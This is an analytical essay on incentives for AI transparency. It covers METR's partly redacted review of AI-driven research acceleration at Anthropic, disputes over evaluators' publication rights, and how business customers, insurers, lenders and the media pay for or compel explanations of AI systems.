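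Anthropic had far more information about its own operation than outsiders did, but it was still uncertain what that information meant. Its staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a figure that METR treated as very loose evidence. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI saved a day or two of coding on each experiment. But a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computing power to run them.

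### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether the report's findings depended significantly on what was missing. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

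The table below draws on the published findings and on Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts.

| Subject | Did METR see the evidence? | What readers received |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including unreleased models | Yes | An estimate of growth, its margin of error and the results of other methods |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | Yes | Only that they exist |
| Algorithmic progress, meaning more capability from the same computing power | Yes | Only that estimates exist |
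| Bottlenecks that could slow research | Yes | A general conclusion without the details |
| Forecasts for future models | Yes | No figures |
| Interviews and staff polls | Yes | Selected remarks and averages |
| How Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety | No, because Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | That Anthropic had dropped it |

The headline figure depends less on trust than this table might suggest, because a reader with only the published benchmark analysis would reach nearly the same central estimate, with a similar range. Trust matters more for explaining why progress accelerated and judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz says METR found no bottleneck likely to stop it, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR's finding may be the one that a government planning for next year most needs to check.

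The dropped check is a different and possibly worse problem than redaction. METR has read the pages Anthropic redacts and can say whether they support the conclusion. But nobody outside the company has seen how it divides its computing power, and METR had reached no conclusion when the check ended. A company can also boast about its spending on safety more easily than it can prove it, and a rough percentage would probably tell rivals little about how to train a better model. METR could at least report that Anthropic had dropped the check, so readers know this information is missing.

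### Two versions of one risk report

Outsiders can compare what Anthropic published in August with what it wrote privately, because it gave METR the private version of its risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

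The public statement was literally true and matched the company's best guess, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was. Grossman's suspicious buyer, who takes "at least six" to mean six, would have taken "not yet" twice as fast to mean almost twice as fast, which was close to the company's estimate. He would still have missed the company's doubt about whether it had already passed 2. Less suspicious readers, like many receivers in the laboratory games, could easily have pictured something nearer 1.5.

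The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the August report, so for most of that time outsiders had only the company's wording.

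Anthropic also volunteers a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind. He found that the August one disclosed much new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to publish, although he assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported internal data to show that AI was speeding up AI development. A company intent on hiding its acceleration would hardly have published that data or given METR access. The dispute is about which evidence to disclose and who decides.

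### Why publishing could do harm

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company said the redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

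This argument is stronger than an ordinary trade-secret claim because it concerns harm to everyone. When a rival laboratory copies a faster way of building more powerful AI, its users gain, but everyone may face dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready. The gain to rivals, t, was positive in the insurer's calculation but could be negative here.

Suppose that an AI developer is deciding whether to publish detailed evidence about its acceleration, with these invented figures:

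| Choice | b | c | l | e | t | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, if faster rivals are good for society | 2 | 1 | 10 | 12 | +6 | −9 | +9 |
| Publish, if faster rivals are bad for society | 2 | 1 | 10 | 12 | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Show an evaluator, who publishes conclusions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −1 | +6 |

If faster rivals are harmful, the company is right to keep the details from the public, and showing them to an evaluator is much better than either full publication or silence. Full publication is best if faster rivals are harmless, and the company's secrecy then leaves society worse off by 3, even with an evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry in September to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. The company's position is consistent with that call, and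 it also protects the company's profits.

Outsiders can't tell from a redaction alone whether a company wants to avoid accelerating its rivals or to hide embarrassing facts, but they could learn something from how long the redaction lasts. Information about training methods loses its value to rivals as they discover the same methods. A company worried only about accelerating rivals could therefore agree to lift each redaction after, say, a year, unless an evaluator found that the information was still dangerous, while a company hiding embarrassing facts would resist.

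The case for redacting is also probably stronger for details about bottlenecks than for a single summary figure, such as a rate of progress. Rivals can learn from the figure that something worked, but an account of what is holding research back may show them where to spend money. A rival could still conclude from the figure alone that an approach is worth trying.

### The dispute over publication rights

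In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone stationed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

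*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds the dates and the companies' replies. The two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and findings and decide what to publish. New firms, however, must submit their reports for its review and approval until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it was asking for sign-off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to strike out confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts.

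These replies are compatible with the anonymous accounts, because an evaluator can be free to write any conclusion while the company controls how much of the supporting evidence readers see. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) described six evaluators whose conclusions the company could not veto. The November report fits that description, and it is also the one from which Anthropic cut most of the best evidence.

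Anthropic's arrangement for new firms is harder to defend. A newcomer may well misread Anthropic's data, which is a reason for the company to check drafts for errors. But it doesn't need a right of approval for that, because it could publish a reply instead. New evaluators also have the least reputation to lose and, often, the most to gain from another contract.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each evaluator that holds a laboratory's secrets is another target for attackers. But under the proposed safeguards, employees may be less frank in front of a colleague, and evaluators who can work at only one laboratory at a time can't easily compare several.

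### How far an evaluator narrows the gap

METR had already worked under confidentiality several times, and the effect on readers varied a great deal.

| METR's work | What the company withheld | Did it matter to METR's conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Parts of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context for an interim report | No |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Small technical details | In two places, and METR thought the redactions appropriate |
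| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Internal tests, monitoring data and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised | The report relied heavily on them |
| Risk report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Little of importance | No, except where METR said so |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the most informative evidence | Yes |

Lucas Sato of METR gave the list for GPT-5 when a reader asked, and added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's earlier reviews dealt largely with whether models might misbehave, while a study of how fast a company improves its models requires exactly the information its competitors would like to have. Because the subject changed, the table doesn't show that Anthropic has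 become more secretive.

The sabotage review shows how an evaluator can make redactions easier to accept. Anthropic gave METR both the complete report and the redacted one, and asked it to comment publicly on how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. It concluded that publishing the missing passages would have done little for transparency or safety, and might have done harm. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the hidden evidence on how its models differed, and the final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared such evidence with METR.

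Anthropic marked no redactions in its February 2026 report for METR to comment on, because it described the internal evidence instead of including it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A company can thus avoid a check it would face for redacting evidence by summarising the evidence instead. A rule that covered only redactions would encourage companies to write summaries.

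Readers usually can't tell when an owner is withholding something, but marked redactions show them that something is missing, which restores one of the conditions for voluntary disclosure. Buyers in Milgrom's model would then assume the worst, but it isn't clear what the worst is here. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine them. A suspicious reader can therefore do little more than take a wider range of outcomes seriously.

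Readers of the November report must also take several things on trust:

- They rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, "much more than would be ideal", in its own words.
- They rely on Anthropic to have given METR complete and accurate records. METR worked from documents and interviews and ran no tests of its own on the unreleased models, so it might not have noticed a missing file.
- They rely on METR to stay independent. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future.

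Funding is less of a worry for METR than for most evaluators, since it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund embedded evaluators, and no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. Fear of losing access can make an evaluator almost as cautious as fear of losing its fee.

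A public body with legal powers could require Anthropic to hand over the data on computing power that it withheld from METR, while still keeping the details from competitors, as a court does under a protective order. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but he supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Members of Congress would need help interpreting it, and METR's staff, who have already read much of it, would be the obvious people to ask.

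## Where customers, insurers and lenders already pay for explanations

Many companies explain themselves without a subpoena because they earn more that way. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that markets generally supply too little legibility. In the insurer's sum, b exceeds c + l because somebody who wants the explanation can reward the company for it.

### Business customers

If AI software wrongly blocks customers' payments, the bank that bought it has to answer to those customers and to its regulator, so it asks for evidence before it signs a contract. In computer security, demand for evidence has created a standard product, the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's security controls. Software suppliers pay for these reports because large customers ask to see them.

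The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to do the same for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. According to LRQA, an assurance firm that works with the standard, auditors examine a supplier's policies, controls and safeguards, and its agents go through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. Early adopters include UiPath, Intercom and the voice-agent company ElevenLabs. Their willingness to pay is consistent with the higher transparency scores of AI developers that sell mainly to businesses.

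Zeltser, in a guide to the certificate, advises buyers to check in the report which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered, since a supplier may sell several agents and have only one certified. The guide also describes a conflict of interest, in that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a bad agent they had certified. That is a fair answer for harm that leads to an insurance claim, but AIUC would not lose money on other harm.

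Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how strong business customers' demand for safer AI can be. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because each agency gains from the sales it takes from rivals, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

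The provider may spend too little on safety because its work helps every agency, but it recovers only what it can win in bargaining over fees. In a hypothetical case where the work costs $6 million and saves the agencies $10 million, a provider that can raise its fees by half the saving loses $1 million. Providers may underspend on documentation shared by many customers for the same reason, although Tsoy models safety training, not explanation. Tsoy also covers only everyday accidents that cost the agencies something, which leaves out the harm to a customer who follows bad legal advice and never complains.

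### Insurers

An insurer that covers a company against lawsuits has a reason to learn how the company's AI works. Suppose two clinics use AI to sort referrals, and claims will average $10,000 a year against one and $90,000 against the other. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each $50,000. The safer clinic would then overpay by $40,000 and might leave, and the insurer would be covering only the riskier clinic, at a loss. If a review costs $5,000, the insurer can charge the safer clinic $15,000, so that clinic gains $35,000 by opening its records. The other clinic can refuse a review, but the insurer will infer from the refusal that it is riskier and charge it more, as the theory of unraveling predicts.

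Since late 2025, many insurers have prepared to exclude AI risks from cover instead of examining them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). By the middle of the year, 2,369 exclusion records were in force in 49 states (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). The insurer Berkley has written its own, wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

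These numbers overstate how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion and never use it. AIG said it had no plans to apply the ones it had filed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. A lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management expects insurers to adopt some kind of exclusion quickly, but thinks some will cover the risk at a higher price to win customers from stricter rivals.

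Opacity is one reason for insurers' retreat. An executive at Mosaic, an insurer that covers some software with AI features but has declined risks from large language models, called AI outputs "too much of a black box". According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers also cite the difficulty of modelling losses and the possibility of very large ones. An explanation from one clinic would do little to reduce the risk of very large losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

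Some insurers sell cover for AI and ask for evidence in return. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance) reports that Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality and that Munich Re sells warranties on a model's performance. A performance warranty resembles Grossman's guarantee, because the customer can rely on it without understanding the model. *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* (Insurtech Insights) reports that ElevenLabs became the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks on its voice agents. Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that passing the audit could get a company better terms, much as airbags get drivers cheaper car insurance.

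This mechanism is sensible but new, and the best account of it comes from people with a stake in it. Trout and several of the co-authors work for AIUC. They admit that underwriters often don't look closely. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

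Companies may also see no reason to open their records to insurers because they wrongly believe they are already covered. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that many firms have lost cover without knowing it. Fenwick adds that insurers can narrow cover by reading existing clauses more strictly, which a policyholder may discover only when it makes a claim.

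Insurers themselves also produce too little of some kinds of information. Every insurer would price AI risk better with a shared record of incidents, but each would prefer that the others contribute to it. Trout and colleagues call parts of this system public goods and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. As a precedent for voluntary cooperation, they cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical products.

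An insurer values explanations only for their effect on the claims it expects to pay. If a clinic's system does $1 million of harm a year and patients recover a tenth of it, the insurer cares about that $100,000. Explaining the system to patients might raise the amount they recover to $400,000. The insurer therefore has reason to want full records for itself and to want the clinic to explain nothing to patients, although no source here shows an insurer asking a client for that.

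### Lenders

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that turn down an applicant to give her the main reasons or tell her that she can request them. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still meet this requirement.

This duty affects which model a lender builds. Suppose a lender expects a model that cannot produce reasons to save it $2 million a year in bad loans but cost it $5 million in penalties and lawsuits. The lender will choose a simpler model or pay engineers to get reasons out of the complex one. American credit scores come with short codes for the factors that lowered the score most, such as high card balances. Equifax, a credit bureau, constrained a neural network so that it could produce these codes.

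Lenders' letters explaining credit denials show that a firm can explain millions of consequential decisions and stay in business. They are weaker evidence of private demand for explanations, because Congress had to require them. A lender can benefit from giving a useful reason, since an applicant who pays down her cards may return as a good customer, but the lender also chooses which true reason to give.

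A badly designed explanation can harm the person who trusts it. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studies people who change their behaviour after an explanation. Its example is car insurance, and the figures here are invented. A customer reads that a tracking device would cut her premium by $200, and fitting it costs her $150 in money and trouble. If the real cut is $100, she ends up $50 worse off. To prevent this, an explanation must never exaggerate the benefit of a change, which popular explanation tools don't guarantee.

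Vo and colleagues propose that the company recommend one specific change and state the exact result. The customer can then see that she would spend $150 to save $100, and does nothing. They prove that a customer who responds sensibly never loses by such an offer, and in their experiments the company's predictions stayed accurate. The guarantee requires the company to state the result truthfully and keep its model unchanged until she reapplies. It ensures only that she is no worse off than if she had done nothing. The company still picks the recommendation, and she doesn't learn whether the original premium was fair.

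### Applicants who respond to the rules

Firms sometimes gain by publishing a rule even when applicants will try to game it. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models a firm that screens job applicants by algorithm. Some of the traits the algorithm uses make people better workers, while others are merely common among good workers.

In this invented example, all values are in thousands of dollars. Of 100 applicants, 50 are able and 50 are less able. An able worker is worth 10 to the firm, and a less able one costs it 10. The firm secretly favours CVs that mention a certain hobby, which 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the others have. If it publishes this rule, everybody will claim the hobby and the rule will become useless. The firm can instead announce that it will hire people who complete a training course. The course makes a worker worth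 1 more, and it takes time and effort valued at 3 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. A job is worth 8 to whoever gets it, so only the able applicants take the course.

| | Secret hobby rule | Published course rule |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants hired | 40 | 50 |
| Less able applicants hired | 10 | 0 |
| Firm's profit | 300 | 550 |
| Gain to able applicants | 320 | 250 |
| Gain to less able applicants | 80 | 0 |
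| Total | 700 | 800 |

The firm has to disclose its rule for this to work, because applicants won't take a course unless they know it counts. Wang and colleagues find that the firm can gain from disclosure even when its secret rule relied mostly on traits that applicants can fake very easily, like the hobby. Owners who refuse to disclose a rule usually give this kind of faking as their reason.

The firm's gain depends on the course being much harder for less able applicants. If it cost them 6 instead of 12, they would all take it, and the firm could no longer tell the groups apart. Hiring everyone would earn the firm only 100, so it would do better to keep the hobby rule secret.

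Applicants can lose from openness. In the table, even the able ones are worse off as a group, because although more of them get jobs, all of them now pay for the course. Wang and colleagues likewise find that transparency doesn't always help the people it applies to. Since the firm gains here while applicants lose, private and social returns to openness can differ for reasons other than outsiders gaining more than owners.

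As Carnegie Mellon University's summary notes, the model leaves out privacy and competition as reasons for secrecy, so the lost advantage l is zero. Most firms still keep their algorithms secret, perhaps because they fear their rivals or overestimate the damage from gaming. Openness may also encourage the wrong kind of effort. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of AI in recruitment, suggests that openness may reduce interviewees' stress but also encourage them to manage the impression they make.

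### When the buyer's interest produces explanation

These markets suggest that a company explains itself without a law requiring it to when the person who would be harmed is also the buyer, has bargaining power, can check the explanation, and can go elsewhere.

The conditions follow from the owner's sum. Let e be the total gain to outsiders from an explanation, as before, and let h be the share of it that the buyer receives. Let k, from 0 to 1, be how well she can tell a true explanation from an empty one. Let a be the share of her gain that she can turn into a reward for the company, by paying more, or by a credible threat to leave. The company's benefit is then

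b = h × k × a × e

and it explains if b is greater than c + l. Bargaining power and the option to leave both affect a. A small customer with many suppliers can leave but may not be missed, while a large customer with only one possible supplier can complain but is probably bluffing if it threatens to go.

Suppose e is $8 million, and c and l are $1 million each because a confidential explanation reveals little to rivals. A bank buying software might have h = 0.9, k = 0.8 and a = 0.6, which gives b = $3.5 million, so the supplier explains. If the bank had no competent engineers and k fell to 0.4, b would be $1.7 million and the supplier would not explain. Because the terms multiply, a complete failure of one condition makes b zero, however strong the other three are.

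| Who wants the explanation | Is she the buyer? | Has she bargaining power? | Can she check it? | Can she go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank buying software | Yes | Often | Yes, with engineers or an auditor | Usually |
| Liability insurer | In effect, for claims it must pay | Yes | Partly | Yes, by excluding the risk |
| Refused borrower | She hoped to be | Little | Hardly | Yes, to other lenders |
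| Patient in an employer's health plan | No, the employer is | Little | Rarely | By changing plan or job |
| Benefit claimant | No | None | Rarely | No |

An employer that chooses its workers' health insurer has plenty of bargaining power. It could ask every bidder how often independent doctors overturn the insurer's refusals, and move thousands of members if the rate is high. But a wrong refusal mainly harms the patient. The employer suffers somewhat when staff are ill or angry, so h is perhaps 0.2. With k = 0.5 and a = 0.6, b comes to about $0.5 million, well below the $2 million cost.

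That estimate may be generous. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Each refused claim saves the employer money, so it may prefer a strict system that nobody examines closely. An employer that competes hard for staff, or negotiates with a strong union, has more reason to ask for explanations. The patient can sometimes switch plans once a year, if her employer offers more than one, but she would lack the figures she needs to choose.

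None of the four conditions holds for the benefit claimant. She pays no price that could fall, the agency isn't hurt if she leaves, and no other agency pays the benefit. The agency buys the software and could demand documentation from the supplier, but Brauneis and Goodman found through their requests that agencies often hadn't. Even with good documentation, only the agency would have the information, and it gains when fewer people appeal. The claimant's influence has to come from elsewhere, such as a court, a legal aid lawyer or an election.

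### How much reaches outsiders

Most of the explanation that markets pay for is private. Suppliers usually show SOC 2 reports to customers who promise to keep them confidential, and a separate, shorter kind of report exists for the public. Someone who phones a company and reaches an ElevenLabs agent can learn that the agent has a certificate, but not which simulated attacks succeeded. An underwriter's file on a clinic stays with the underwriter. A borrower who is refused a loan gets the reasons for her own refusal, but would have to compare letters with many other borrowers to see a pattern. Of the four markets, only the hiring model requires the firm to tell everyone affected.

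These markets work partly because the explanations are confidential. Confidentiality keeps l small, and a customer that wants an advantage over its rivals would value an explanation less if everybody could read it. A law that forced suppliers to publish everything they show a buyer might lead them to show buyers less.

Outsiders who never see the report can still benefit from it. If the bank's engineers find that the software wrongly blocks payments from one neighbourhood, the supplier may fix it for everyone. This works for faults that also cost the bank money. If a fault saves the buyer money, as when a system refuses too much care, the buyer may be happy to leave it alone.

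Explanations produced for private reasons can also leave records that others can use later. UnitedHealth's AI review board produced papers that patients' lawyers later obtained. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying insurance for AI agents to controls that customers, insurers and regulators could all inspect. Regulators would then benefit from checks that others had a reason to pay for. But Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make developers more open on many of the subjects where they are least open.

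Journalists could in principle make owners lose money when their AI harms outsiders. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who choose whether to make safe products and users who can pay for reports on them. Suppose a developer earns 10 from each user, safety costs it 5 per user, and every user follows reports that are right 90% of the time. A safe developer earns 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 10 = 1, so safety is more profitable. If reports are right only 70% of the time, the safe developer earns 2 and the unsafe one earns 3. With these figures, safety is more profitable only if reports are right more than 75% of the time.

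In their simulations, safe development also collapses when reports cost users too much or safety costs developers too much. Given the payoffs, once every developer is safe, a user does better by trusting all of them and not paying for reports, which removes developers' reason to be safe.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give real cases in which media coverage worked. Apple, for example, apologised and changed its practice after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. Apple's customers could buy another phone, as users in the model can refuse a product, but a benefit claimant has no such choice, so coverage of her case has to embarrass a minister instead. It is also harder for journalists to be right 75% of the time when an owner keeps its records confidential.
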